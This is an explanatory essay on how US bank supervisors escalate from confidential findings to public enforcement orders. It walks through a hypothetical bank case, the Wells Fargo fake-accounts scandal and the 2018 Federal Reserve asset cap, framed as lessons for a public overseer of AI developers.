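# Escalating sanctions in bank supervision, the Wells Fargo asset cap, and what an AI overseer could take from them

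## How US bank supervisors move from private findings to public orders

Bank supervisors are public officials who continually check that each bank is solvent, competently run and within the law, and press it to fix any problems. In the United States they do this mainly through examinations. Examiners read loan files, risk reports and audit papers, question managers, and then write to the bank about its weaknesses. They also rate the bank, most famously on the CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks in satisfactory condition generally receive ratings every 12 to 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, while the largest typically go through several examinations a year.

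Most of what examiners find never becomes public. They report it to the bank in confidence, often as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding that the bank must correct. If the bank does not correct it, the supervisor can turn to stronger measures, a process called escalation. These measures include public orders that a federal court will enforce and, at the extreme, the loss of deposit insurance. Any public body that oversaw the developers of the most capable AI models would also have to decide what to do about a developer that knows of a defect and does not repair it.

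Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks, a total of 986 institutions in July 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and is the federal supervisor of state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. It supervised 2,700 institutions in March 2026. Both counts come from the two agencies' August 2026 rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system and the holding companies that own banks, whether national or state-chartered.

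A holding company is a parent that owns one or more banks and often other financial businesses. The Fed supervises the parent, while the bank's charter determines who supervises the bank. For example, the Fed supervises Wells Fargo & Company, and the OCC supervises its main subsidiary, Wells Fargo Bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires the Fed to rely as far as possible on the bank supervisor's work when it assesses the parent. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told Fed staff not to repeat that work just because they would prefer to examine differently. However, only the Fed can serve a cease-and-desist order on a holding company. The FDIC has backup enforcement power because its insurance fund pays when a bank fails. It can recommend an enforcement action to another supervisor. After 60 days without that action or an acceptable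 plan, the FDIC's board can vote to act itself if the bank is unsound or the fund is at risk.

### From examiners' comments to section 8

Private findings are older than public orders. In 1951 the OCC told its examiners that the page headed "Matters Requiring Attention" was one of the most important in the examination report. The OCC and FDIC cite this passage to show that the practice came before their main enforcement powers. Before 1966, supervisors had few options between written criticism and drastic steps such as ending a bank's deposit insurance. Congress filled the gap with the Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966, which created the cease-and-desist order and a temporary order for emergencies. For savings associations, the temporary order originally required a threat of insolvency, "substantial" loss of assets or earnings, or serious harm to savers; the current wording is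 looser.

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act grants both powers and is the source of almost every formal measure. The Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution* gives its current text. A supervisor can act under section 8 when a bank breaks a law, a written agreement or a condition attached to an approval. It can also act against an "unsafe or unsound practice". This ground matters most because the supervisor does not have to prove that the bank broke any rule.

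Congress did not define "unsafe or unsound practice". During the hearings on the 1966 Act, John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then oversaw savings and loan associations, offered a description that members read into the record of both chambers. Under the Horne standard, the phrase covers any act or omission "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose possible consequences, if it continues, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that administer the insurance funds. The harm need only be possible, but the standard sets a higher bar for how serious it must be.

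Some courts adopted the standard but limited it. In 1981 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called it authoritative in a case about Gulf Federal, a Louisiana savings association. But the court refused to let the Board intervene just because customers might lose confidence in the fairness of the association's contracts. On that reading, a supervisor can act only when a practice threatens the institution's finances, and unfairness to customers is not enough by itself. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a narrower definition by regulation.

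### The measures in order

The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the manual its staff follow, divides enforcement into informal actions, which are normally private, and formal actions, which are normally public. Observations and MRAs come before either. The sequence across the three agencies is listed below, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Who issues it | Legal basis | Public? | Can a court enforce it? | If the bank ignores it |
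|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Examiners of all three agencies | Power to examine | No | No | No direct result; the facts may affect ratings |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Examiners of all three agencies | Power to examine | No | No | Lower rating, informal or formal action |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Fed examiners | Power to examine | No | No | As for an MRA, with more urgency |
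| Board resolution or commitment letter | The bank, at the request of the Fed or FDIC | Voluntary undertaking | No | No | Memorandum or formal action |
| Memorandum of understanding | Supervisor and bank jointly | Voluntary undertaking | No | No | Strong evidence for a formal action |
| Written agreement | Supervisor and bank jointly | Recognized in section 8 | Yes | No | Penalties or a cease-and-desist order |
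| Cease-and-desist order | The bank's federal supervisor; the Fed for a holding company | Section 8(b) | Yes | Yes | Court action, penalties; willful breach is a ground for receivership |
| Temporary order | As above | Section 8(c) | Only the notice of charges | Yes | Injunction, penalties |
| Civil money penalty | As above | Section 8(i) | Yes | Yes | Suit to collect, in which the court may not review the penalty |
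| Removal or ban of an individual | As above | Section 8(e) | Yes | Yes | Criminal offense |
| Termination of deposit insurance | FDIC board only | Section 8(a) | Yes | Takes effect by itself, subject to appeal | The bank's cooperation is unnecessary |

An observation puts almost no pressure on a bank to act. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agency's manual on findings, bars examiners from demanding a plan in response to an observation, tracking what the bank does about it, or upgrading it to a matter requiring attention (MRA) merely because the bank did nothing. Examiners can still issue an MRA if the facts later justify one.

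The MRA is the first measure that obliges the bank to act. Each one covers a single concern and has five parts, which OCC staff call the Five Cs: the concern, its cause, its consequence if nothing changes, the corrective action examiners expect, and management's commitment, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible. Examiners must avoid phrases such as "we recommend", which make the work sound optional. They normally check progress each quarter and mark the MRA past due if the bank misses the deadline or the fix does not work. They close it after validating that the fix is in place and effective. The Fed issues an MRIA for more significant deficiencies that the bank must correct as a priority.

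The OCC and FDIC base these findings on their "visitorial" powers, the general authority to inspect a bank and demand reports. They rejected a commenter's argument that the findings depend on section 8. A bank must correct the problem an MRA identifies, but failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Section 8 also does not provide a fine for that failure, though it may provide one for an underlying violation of law. An MRA's force therefore depends on whether the supervisor can and will take further action.

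There are practical reasons to keep findings confidential. Managers speak more freely to examiners when their answers stay private, and news of a weakness could set off the withdrawals that supervision is meant to prevent. The Federal Reserve publishes totals without naming banks. At the end of 2025, the 41 largest institutions under its supervision, those with at least $100 billion in assets (US assets, for foreign banks), had 457 open MRAs and MRIAs, or about 11 each. Because the individual findings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a supervisor is pressing a bank to fix them or letting deadlines pass. One commenter on the 2026 rule complained instead that heavy use of MRAs had moved regulatory decisions out of public rulemaking and into private dealings with one bank at a time.

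When a bank fails to correct an MRA, the supervisor can ask the directors to pass a board resolution committing to the repair, or ask the bank to promise it in a commitment letter. The Fed and the FDIC use both, but neither appears on what the OCC calls a complete list of its informal actions. The OCC's usual next step is a memorandum of understanding, which it drafts to look like a formal order but which is not legally binding. The directors sign the memorandum, and if they break it, the supervisor has evidence that promises are not enough. The OCC generally does not offer a memorandum to a bank that has already engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice or a substantive violation of law, and considers a formal action instead.

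Supervisors have a separate process for serious control weaknesses that may never cost the bank much money. Congress required the agencies to set safety and soundness standards, and when a bank falls short of them, the OCC can send a private notice of deficiency. The bank generally has 30 days to respond with a plan. If it submits no acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, the OCC must issue a public safety and soundness order, which a court can enforce.

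The written agreement, which the OCC calls a formal agreement, makes the matter public. The directors and the agency sign it, and the agency can fine the bank for breaching it. But the agency cannot ask a judge to enforce the agreement, because the enforcement clause of section 8 covers only notices and orders.

Courts can enforce a cease-and-desist order. The supervisor first serves a notice of charges, which states the facts and normally sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later. In an OCC case, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision to the Comptroller, who heads the agency and makes the final decision. The bank then has 30 days to petition a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The order can forbid a practice and require the bank to correct problems. Under Section 8, the agency can require restitution, the sale of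 loans or other assets, the cancellation of contracts, the hiring of qualified officers, limits on the bank's growth, and any other action it considers appropriate. The Fed used the power to limit growth when it capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018.

A bank can avoid the hearing by agreeing to the order. The document is then usually titled "consent order", but it has the same form and legal effect as an order issued after a hearing. Under section 8, a bank that consents also gives up its right to appeal the order.

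Once the supervisor has filed charges, it can issue a temporary order before the hearing, which takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. To do this, the supervisor must determine that the conduct is likely to cause insolvency, drain assets or earnings significantly, weaken the bank or otherwise harm depositors before the case ends. The order can include any of the corrective measures available in a final order, including limits on growth. The bank has ten days to ask a district court to set it aside. The supervisor can also issue a temporary order if a bank's records are so incomplete that examiners cannot determine its financial condition. That order can require the bank to restore the records or stop the activity that caused the gap.

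Civil money penalties can accompany an order or stand alone. The text of section 8 sets three tiers, each for every day that the breach continues, and later inflation adjustments have raised the amounts:

- up to $5,000 for violating a law, an order, a written agreement or a condition attached to an approval;
- up to $25,000 for such a violation, a reckless unsafe practice or a breach of fiduciary duty, if it also forms part of a pattern, causes more than minimal loss or brings the offender a gain;
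- up to $1 million, or 1 percent of a bank's assets if that is less, for knowing misconduct that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain.

Supervisors can also remove a director or officer, or ban anyone else connected with a bank. To do so, the agency normally has to show that the person committed misconduct, that it led to a loss for the bank, harm to depositors or a gain for the person, and that it involved either personal dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The ban covers every insured bank in the country, and the agency can open a case up to six years after a person resigns or otherwise leaves.

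Only the FDIC can terminate a bank's deposit insurance, and its board may not delegate the decision. The board first notifies the bank's main supervisor, so that the supervisor can get the bank to correct the problem, and normally waits 30 days before it serves notice on the bank. A hearing follows. After termination, existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years, but new deposits are uninsured. A national bank that loses its insurance closes, because the OCC must appoint a receiver. It is hard to make the threat of termination credible against a very large bank, because its failure would hurt many people who had no part in its misconduct.

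Supervisors do not have to take these measures one at a time. They can go straight to an order or stay with a private finding for years. The OCC describes escalation as its general approach and asks staff for the least intervention reasonably necessary, but it reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time. It expects to move faster against large or complex banks and may abandon gradual steps where a bank could fail. It also considers whether managers are willing and able to fix the problem, which two careful examiners might judge differently.

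### Prompt corrective action

Congress removed part of that discretion in 1991 with a scheme called prompt corrective action. Regulators use ratios of capital, the owners' funds that absorb a bank's losses, to place each insured bank in one of five categories. The restrictions accumulate as the bank falls from one category to the next.

A well-capitalized bank may not pay dividends or management fees that would leave it undercapitalized. An adequately capitalized bank also faces restrictions on brokered deposits, which are deposits obtained through intermediaries. An undercapitalized bank faces limits on asset growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business, and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. If a bank is significantly undercapitalized, it also faces restrictions on executives' pay, and the supervisor must take at least one further step from a list that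 includes forcing it to recapitalize, reducing its assets and dismissing directors. A bank in the lowest category, with tangible equity of 2 percent of assets or less, must go into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless the supervisor obtains an extension or agrees with the FDIC that another course would cost the insurance fund less.

The mandatory limits, including the one on growth, bind the bank as soon as it has notice of its category. The supervisor does not have to bring charges and cannot delay the limits. It chooses which further steps to take and imposes them through a public directive that a court can enforce.

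Supervisors can, if they choose to, use discretionary escalation to address weak governance, fraud or failing technology while a bank is still profitable. Prompt corrective action leaves them less room for delay, but it is triggered only by low capital, and capital can look healthy long after other problems begin. The OCC and FDIC give the example of a bank without adequate plans for emergency funding, which could fail under stress even if its finances show no harm.

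Section 8 combines the two approaches in one field, the prevention of money laundering. The supervisor must issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank lacks a proper program against money laundering or fails to correct a problem with its program that the supervisor has already reported. The separate safety and soundness standards likewise require an order when a bank fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan.

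### One deficiency, from first finding to public order

Lindenmere National Bank is a hypothetical bank with $40 billion in assets that the OCC supervises under the time limits in the agency's 2026 manuals.

On January 11, 2027, examiners begin reviewing how the bank would meet a wave of withdrawals. They find that its emergency plan relies on borrowing against securities it has already pledged to another lender. In their March 1 letter, they classify this as an MRA. The problem arose because two departments keep separate collateral records, and it could lead to a failure that costs the insurance fund money. The letter also includes an observation that the treasury committee keeps thin minutes. The bank is not required to act on the observation and does not. It has 30 days to respond to the MRA, and by March 31 management has made the treasurer responsible and promised a single collateral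 record by September 30.

Examiners check progress in June and find the work on schedule. But by the deadline the new record covers only half of the securities and the bank has not asked for an extension, so the MRA is past due. On November 15 the OCC decides to seek a memorandum of understanding. The bank's board receives the draft on December 13 and signs it on January 10, 2028. Depositors and shareholders are not told about any of this, and with narrow exceptions the bank may not disclose it to them.

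The OCC has until May 9, 120 days after the signature, to make its first compliance check. Examiners return on April 3 and find the same securities still pledged twice. Meanwhile, the bank has grown by attracting large uninsured deposits, and a big withdrawal in February forced it to sell bonds at a loss. The examiners conclude that the practice is likely to do material harm if it continues. That makes it an unsafe or unsound practice, and a memorandum is no longer the usual response.

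On June 5 the OCC decides on a cease-and-desist order, and on June 26 it delivers a draft to the directors, who have 30 days to sign. If they refuse, the OCC will serve a notice of charges, which it typically posts on its website. They sign on July 20, and the consent order becomes public that day, more than 16 months after the first finding. It requires a complete collateral record and bars the bank from increasing its total assets until the OCC has validated the repair. If the bank grows anyway, the OCC can fine it for every day of the breach and ask a federal district court to enforce the limit.

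## Wells Fargo before 2018: years of findings that did not stop the misconduct

Wells Fargo came out of the 2008 financial crisis with a better reputation than most large US banks, partly because it had avoided the riskiest mortgage products. Its retail division, the Community Bank, relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Management wanted each household to hold eight products, a goal it promoted as "Going for Gr-Eight". In 2010 the average was about six. Thousands of employees tried to meet their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

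Staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, described the methods in a July 2016 memorandum. The House Financial Services Committee's *Did the CFPB Let Wells Fargo "Beat the Rap"?* (2017) reproduces the memorandum in its appendix. Tellers, bankers and junior managers had sales goals and earned extra pay for new products. A new deposit account counted only if it received money soon after opening, so some bankers opened a second account in a customer's name, moved money into it from the customer's main account, and moved the money back within days. The bank called this "simulated funding". Other employees applied for credit cards in customers' names, or activated debit cards by choosing the PINs themselves, often when the branch was closed. Enrolling customers in online banking required an email address, so some employees entered their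 own work address. In California alone, Los Angeles investigators found almost 200,000 customers enrolled under a Wells Fargo address.

In 2010 Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, told examiners that incentive pay for branch employees could not exceed 10 to 20 percent of their cash pay. But employees also feared for their jobs. Managers berated and threatened people who missed quotas, and the bank dismissed thousands who could not or would not meet them, according to the House committee's Republican staff in *Uniquely Flawed* (2020).

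On April 10, 2017, a committee of the bank's independent directors released a 110-page report on the root causes of the misconduct. *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, draws lessons from it for other companies. The directors described "strong deference" to the heads of business lines, who were told to "run it like you own it". Each line could set its own sales strategy, and no company-wide risk department had the authority to challenge it. An internal investigation in 2004 had already found a rise in manipulated sales, but there was "no appetite to change the model".

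This account explains how a division could resist scrutiny, but it comes from a board whose own oversight was in question. The OCC, which supervised the bank itself, examined its own record in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) and found that since 2005 directors had regularly received reports showing that sales violations were the largest category of internal ethics complaints and related dismissals. The directors therefore had a warning, even if managers hid the scale of the problem. The House committee's Democratic staff reported in *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020) that until 2017 a bank policy also let staff use attorney-client privilege to withhold information from regulators and the board.

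### How many accounts

In its first estimates, the bank found about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that appeared to have simulated funding. It also estimated that employees had enrolled more than 565,000 people in credit cards without their consent between May 2011 and September 2015. These figures add up to the total of about 2 million accounts that circulated in 2016. In August 2017, after an outside review, the bank raised its estimate to 3.5 million.

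Much of the difference between the estimates may come from the periods they cover. The Daily Herald reported that the bank had agreed to extend its review back to 2009. Even the larger estimate leaves out the years before 2009, although the directors' report acknowledged that there were problems as early as 2002.

The estimates also depend on how the bank identified unauthorized accounts, which it did from account activity rather than by asking every customer. For deposits, it looked for accounts that received one qualifying deposit within 60 days of opening, lost that money within seven days and then stood at zero. This test could count an account that a customer opened and quickly decided against, and it would miss one where a banker left the money in place for eight days. For credit cards, the bank excluded any card the customer had activated, reasoning that someone who used a card had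 not been harmed. CFPB staff thought the true number was probably higher because of this exclusion. The early total also omitted debit cards, online banking enrollments and about 58,000 business credit cards that the bank counted separately.

### What supervisors knew and did

The OCC's 2017 review came from a unit outside the examination team. Its criticisms carry more weight because the agency was documenting its own failures. Auditors at the Treasury's Office of Inspector General (Treasury OIG) interviewed the examiners and reached a similar conclusion in *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales Practices* (2020). The House committee's Democratic staff had access to confidential letters from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The House staff reports are partisan, and the committee never adopted them, but both parties' staffs concluded that regulators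 had known of serious problems for years and acted too slowly.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2010 | About 700 whistleblower cases alleged that employees were gaming incentive pay | OCC examiners asked Tolstedt, who credited a culture that encouraged complaints; they did not require an analysis | OCC |
| March 22, 2010 | The bank had no company-wide system for complaints | The OCC issued an MRA, a confidential finding that the bank must correct | Treasury OIG |
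| September 30, 2010 | Examiners knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal | The OCC recorded the gap but took no appropriate supervisory action | OCC |
| October 2013 | The complaint system was unfinished; the *Los Angeles Times* reported fake accounts | The OCC closed the MRA on complaints and moved the remaining work into a broader one | OCC |
| November 5, 2013 | Risk management was weak across the holding company | The Federal Reserve and Wells Fargo signed a memorandum of understanding covering nine areas | House Financial Services Committee |
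| January 2014 | Managers reported about 30 dismissals | The OCC put a review of sales practices on its schedule for fiscal year 2015 | Treasury OIG |
| April 3, 2015 | The Community Bank had no formal framework for overseeing sales | The OCC issued its first MRA on sales practices | Treasury OIG |
| May 2015 | Los Angeles sued the bank on May 4 | The OCC began a company-wide review; the CFPB opened its own on May 8 | House Financial Services Committee |
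| June 26, 2015 | Oversight of sales was weak throughout the company | The OCC issued five more MRAs | Treasury OIG |
| July 2015 | The bank's wider compliance program was weak | The OCC took a non-public enforcement action | House Financial Services Committee |
| July 18, 2016 | Further reports from the bank and its consultants confirmed the problem | The OCC concluded that the bank had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices | Treasury OIG |

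The OCC sent the letter containing the MRA on complaints in March 2010, but some accounts date the MRA to 2009 because the letter carries a 2009 number.

### The September 2016 orders

On September 8, 2016, three authorities announced settlements with Wells Fargo that carried $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the CFPB, $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles and $35 million to the OCC. Curry (2016), then head of the OCC, told the Senate Banking Committee that the agency had found "reckless" unsafe or unsound practices. The federal orders required the bank to repay customers, hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices and correct the weaknesses. The OCC also required a company-wide program to monitor sales. Its order covered the five MRAs from June 2015 and the complaints problem the agency had first raised in 2010.

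Wells Fargo earned $22.9 billion in 2015. The combined penalties were about 0.8 percent of that, or three days' profit. They were much larger than the fees customers had lost, which the bank had by then estimated at less than $3 million. However, those fees do not measure what the bank gained. Cross-selling brought in substantial revenue, and the bank promoted its cross-selling success to investors.

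The CFPB could have sought far more. Its staff counted about 2 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,437 even without proof of recklessness, so the statutory maximum exceeded $10 billion, though a court might have ordered much less. The staff recommended settling for at least $100 million, which they considered enough to deter similar violations. In 2017, the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee complained that the CFPB had settled for one cent on the dollar without explaining why, though they took no position on the right amount. In Reuters' *U.S. watchdog settled for small fine over Wells Fargo phony accounts*, a CFPB spokesman defended the penalty as the largest the agency had ever imposed.

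### Why the early measures failed

The misconduct may have continued because the findings were too weak, and they certainly addressed the wrong problem. For five years after the 2010 meeting with Tolstedt, the OCC had no MRA on sales practices. The bank could satisfy the MRA on complaints without changing its quotas, and the centralized process it built in response did not cover whistleblower referrals. The OCC's letter did not identify a root cause or name anyone responsible for the repair, and the agency did not address it to the board. Later MRAs came closer to the problem. One in January 2014 required a program against unfair and deceptive practices, and one in September 2014 dealt with how pay reflected risk. None of the MRAs required the bank to find out why employees were cheating.

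The June 2015 findings addressed the problem directly, including senior management's emphasis on cross-selling. But the OCC sent them to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and not to the board, contrary to its own policy. The OCC then took almost 15 months to turn them into a public order. It is hard to tell how much the findings reduced the misconduct in the meantime, because the bank's first count of suspicious deposit accounts stops in July 2015.

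A somewhat stronger private measure, the Federal Reserve's 2013 memorandum of understanding, did not work either. It gave Wells Fargo's board 60 days to submit a plan for managing risk across the company. Federal Reserve staff rejected the first version in March 2014 and did not accept one until December. A year later, they wrote that continuing weaknesses, including in sales practices, pointed to problems of culture and structure "that further documentation cannot solve". The Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee blamed the Federal Reserve's reliance on private, low-severity letters for five years of delay.

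An earlier public order might have helped, but making an order public did not guarantee that the company would change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued a public order and a penalty over Wells Fargo Financial, a subsidiary where poorly run incentive pay had led employees to steer customers into subprime loans and falsify borrowers' incomes. Wells Fargo did not apply the lesson to its largest retail business, and in October 2016 the Federal Reserve told the company's board that the causes of the new scandal there were "extremely similar".

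The evidence that supervisors failed to follow up is stronger, at least for the OCC between 2010 and 2014. The bank was supposed to correct the complaints problem by April 18, 2011. The OCC extended the deadline three times, finally to January 2014, and then closed the MRA early. According to Treasury OIG, the OCC closed it because the bank had met the most significant of the original requirements and expectations had since risen. The OCC's own reviewers were more critical, finding that the team had closed the MRA before the problem was fully corrected and had transferred the work to a general finding with a target date of January 2016.

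Examiners also repeatedly planned to look at incentives and then did less than planned. In 2011 they replaced a 66-day review of pay below executive level with a 20-day review of how internal auditors covered pay. In 2013 they received a PowerPoint presentation on branch incentives and concluded that nothing in the program encouraged aggressive selling, but they did not test employees' allegations. A separate review of unfair and deceptive practices began in November 2011, and the bank did not receive the results until January 2014. In 2010 examiners did sample 14 whistleblower referrals of various types, and they found no problem with how the bank had resolved them.

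The examiners explained to Treasury OIG that they directed their time to the greatest risks, and that deposit accounts had never seemed likely to make a bank fail. Two other enforcement orders were also taking up staff time, and the compliance team was short of people. The OCC planned its work 6 to 18 months ahead, and senior managers had to approve changes. Wells Fargo's good reputation made its explanations easier to believe, and thirty dismissals looked trivial in a workforce of about 200,000.

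That figure was misleading. The OCC learned only in May 2015 that the bank's investigation of simulated funding had ended with 230 departures. The agency later alleged that even this number misrepresented the problem, because the Community Bank had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. In a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, Wells Fargo admitted that some of the division's leaders had given examiners information that played down the problem in February and May 2015. More meetings with the same managers would probably have produced more reassurance, so examiners needed to check individual accounts and complaints themselves.

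Better checking might have exposed the fraud sooner, but it would not necessarily have made the bank repair its controls. The Federal Reserve did check the bank's progress, and it rejected an inadequate plan and told the board that it was dissatisfied. In October 2016 it downgraded several parts of the company's risk management rating, but it left the overall rating unchanged because it had not found similar weaknesses in the management of financial risks such as bad loans.

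No agency had fined Wells Fargo over the fake accounts before September 2016, so the idea that the bank treated penalties as a cost of business can't explain those earlier years either, though it might help explain what happened afterward. Within a week of the orders, the bank announced an end to product sales goals, and in October Timothy Sloan replaced Stumpf as chief executive. Public anger may have done more to bring about these changes than the $185 million in penalties. Repairing the controls took much longer. In February 2017 the OCC told the bank that it could not approve the bank's plan for compensating customers because key parts were still being developed. In December the CFPB found the bank's compliance plan too vague to assess.

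Some executives seemed more concerned with ending the orders than with complying with them. In April 2017 the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, proposed giving customers only five or six months to claim compensation. Any money left over would go to charity, but only once the OCC and CFPB had lifted their orders. The company also kept pursuing growth. In October 2016 Loughlin had told the board that the Federal Reserve thought new products and acquisitions should wait while the company fixed its weaknesses. Yet the wholesale division's 2017 presentation to investors listed growth as the second of its five priorities.

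This is suggestive, but no document in the House staff reports shows executives weighing a fine against the revenue from cross-selling. Incompetence also explains much of the delay. The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that Wells Fargo lacked people who knew how to manage risk across the company and depended on consultants to write its plans. A larger fine would not have supplied that expertise, though it might have made the board look for it sooner. After the bank paid the penalties, regulators responded to further delay by issuing warnings and rejecting its plans, but the delay triggered no automatic penalty.

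On October 3, 2017, the Federal Reserve issued another MRA on company-wide risk management, which replaced provisions of the 2013 memorandum that the company had still not met. The Federal Reserve had thus returned to a milder measure after the memorandum failed. It again gave the company 60 days to produce a plan, and the company did not produce an acceptable one.

On January 17, 2018, senators complained in a *Letter to the Hon. Joseph Otting, Comptroller of the Currency* (2018) that the OCC had not carried out the recommendations of its own 2017 review. Otting called the charge "completely inaccurate", according to Banking Exchange's *OCC fires back at Senate critics*. The OCC finished carrying out all nine recommendations in June 2018.

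At the end of January 2018, Wells Fargo still lacked the complete complaint system that the OCC had required in March 2010. It also lacked an effective program against unfair and deceptive practices, four years after the OCC had ordered one. The Federal Reserve said in its public order of February 2 that the company had not fully corrected earlier findings.

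## The 2018 order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing

The Fed announced a consent order against the holding company, Wells Fargo & Company, at 6:15 p.m. on Friday, February 2, 2018, after the stock market had closed. The order imposed no fine, but it barred the company from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in total assets it had at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management.

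The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* begins with its reasons. Wells Fargo had not fully corrected problems found earlier, and it had followed a strategy that "emphasized sales and growth" without making sure that managers had a risk framework suited to such a large and complex company. The order also credits the company with cooperating and reporting some of its own failures. By consenting, Wells Fargo gave up its rights to a notice of charges, a hearing and judicial review, so the Fed did not have to prove its case.

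### What the company had to do

Paragraph 1 requires Wells Fargo's board to use the parent company's money and managers to support the bank, including by making sure the bank complies with the OCC and CFPB orders of September 2016. If the bank fails to carry out those orders, the parent could therefore be in breach of the Fed's order too.

Paragraph 2 gave the board 60 days, until April 3, to submit a plan for improving its own work. The directors had to explain how they would keep the company's strategy within the risks it could manage, hold senior managers accountable and avoid leaving board roles unfilled for long. They also had to ensure management set up a company-wide risk department with enough staff and authority. The people in charge of compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, systems or conduct) had to be independent of the business lines and report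 to both the chief risk officer and the board. Pay had to reflect violations of law or company policy.

Paragraph 3 set the same deadline for a second plan, on the compliance and operational risk program. This plan had to cover tests of whether each business line followed the law, early warning indicators of trouble, forecasts of operational losses under stress, and a review of how the company compensated customers it had harmed. The 2013 memorandum of understanding and the October 2017 MRA had also given Wells Fargo 60 days to produce a plan for managing risk. This time the company could not grow until it produced an acceptable plan and carried it out.

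Paragraph 4 required two independent reviews. The first, due by September 30, 2018, would check whether Wells Fargo had made the improvements described in its plans. The second had no set date and would assess whether the improvements worked and would last, once they had become part of ordinary business. Wells Fargo chose the outside experts, which gave them some reason to please the company. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the regional arm of the Fed that oversaw Wells Fargo, could reject the experts or the scope of their work, and could order further reviews if the results didn't satisfy it.

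Paragraph 5, which contains the cap, ends with a threat of further action. Under 5(c), the Fed's Board of Governors may impose "additional restrictions or limits" or take any other lawful action if the company does not make satisfactory progress. The provision sets no deadline and names no next sanction, so Wells Fargo could not tell what would happen if it delayed further. The threat also added little to the Fed's legal powers, because paragraph 13 already preserves the right of the Fed and other agencies to take further action.

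The other paragraphs are mostly administrative. Each plan needed a deadline for every component. The company had ten days to adopt a plan once the San Francisco Fed approved it, and could not change it after approval without permission. The board or one of its committees had to send a written progress report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Paragraph 8 also required the company to help the Fed investigate individuals, including by making present and former directors and employees available for interviews. The San Francisco Fed could extend any deadline.

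### How the cap measured growth

Paragraph 5(a) compares two figures from the financial statements that holding companies file every quarter. One is fixed: total assets on December 31, 2017. The other is the average of total assets over the current quarter and the one before it. The order takes this second figure from the part of the filing that reports averages for each quarter, not balances on its last day. If C is the fixed amount and A is average assets in a quarter, the rule is:

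(A this quarter + A last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ C

The first test was on June 30, 2018, the end of the first full quarter after the order, and it also included assets from January through March. The hypothetical figures below, in trillions of dollars, show how the rule works when C is 1.95.

| Quarter | Average assets | Average with the previous quarter | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | – | – |
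| 2 | 1.97 | 1.95 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.945 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.95 | 1.955 | No |

In the second quarter the bank is $20 billion above the cap, but it complies because it was $20 billion below in the first. It then has to be at least $20 billion below again in the third. In the fifth quarter it breaks the rule with assets exactly at the cap, because it was $10 billion over in the fourth. A quarter above the cap needs a quarter at least as far below it on each side, and a bank cannot carry unused room forward for more than one quarter.

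A bank cannot fully control its size from day to day, since each new deposit adds to its assets. The averaging allowed for some of these swings and made it pointless to shrink for a few days just before a quarter ended. The San Francisco Fed could also approve growth above the limit in advance if the company needed it and the head of supervision at the Board of Governors agreed.

The cap applied to total assets rather than to any particular business, so Wells Fargo could make more consumer loans if it held less of something else. On the night of the announcement, its chief executive, Timothy Sloan, said the bank would cut some commercial deposits, trading assets and short-term investments. According to American Banker's *Fed's stinging Wells rebuke puts all banks on notice*, the categories it could reduce came to about $530 billion and included no consumer deposits.

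### Lifting the cap and ending the order

Paragraph 5(b) lists the conditions for lifting the cap. Wells Fargo had to submit both plans, receive written notice that the Fed accepted them, put them into effect, and complete the first independent review to the Fed's satisfaction. It then needed another written notice confirming that it had met all these conditions.

The second review was not a condition for removing the cap. Wells Fargo (2018) told investors that it would take place afterward. The order had no similar list of conditions for its own termination. It was to stay in force until the Board of Governors terminated it, and until then the company had to comply with all of it, including the second review. Wells Fargo could therefore start growing again before an outside expert had confirmed that its repairs would last, but the Fed would still have an enforceable order if they did not.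 *Wells Fargo Free To Grow After Fed Ends $2T Asset Cap* (Jarvis and Hill, 2025) reports that the Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. The Fed ended the order in March 2026.

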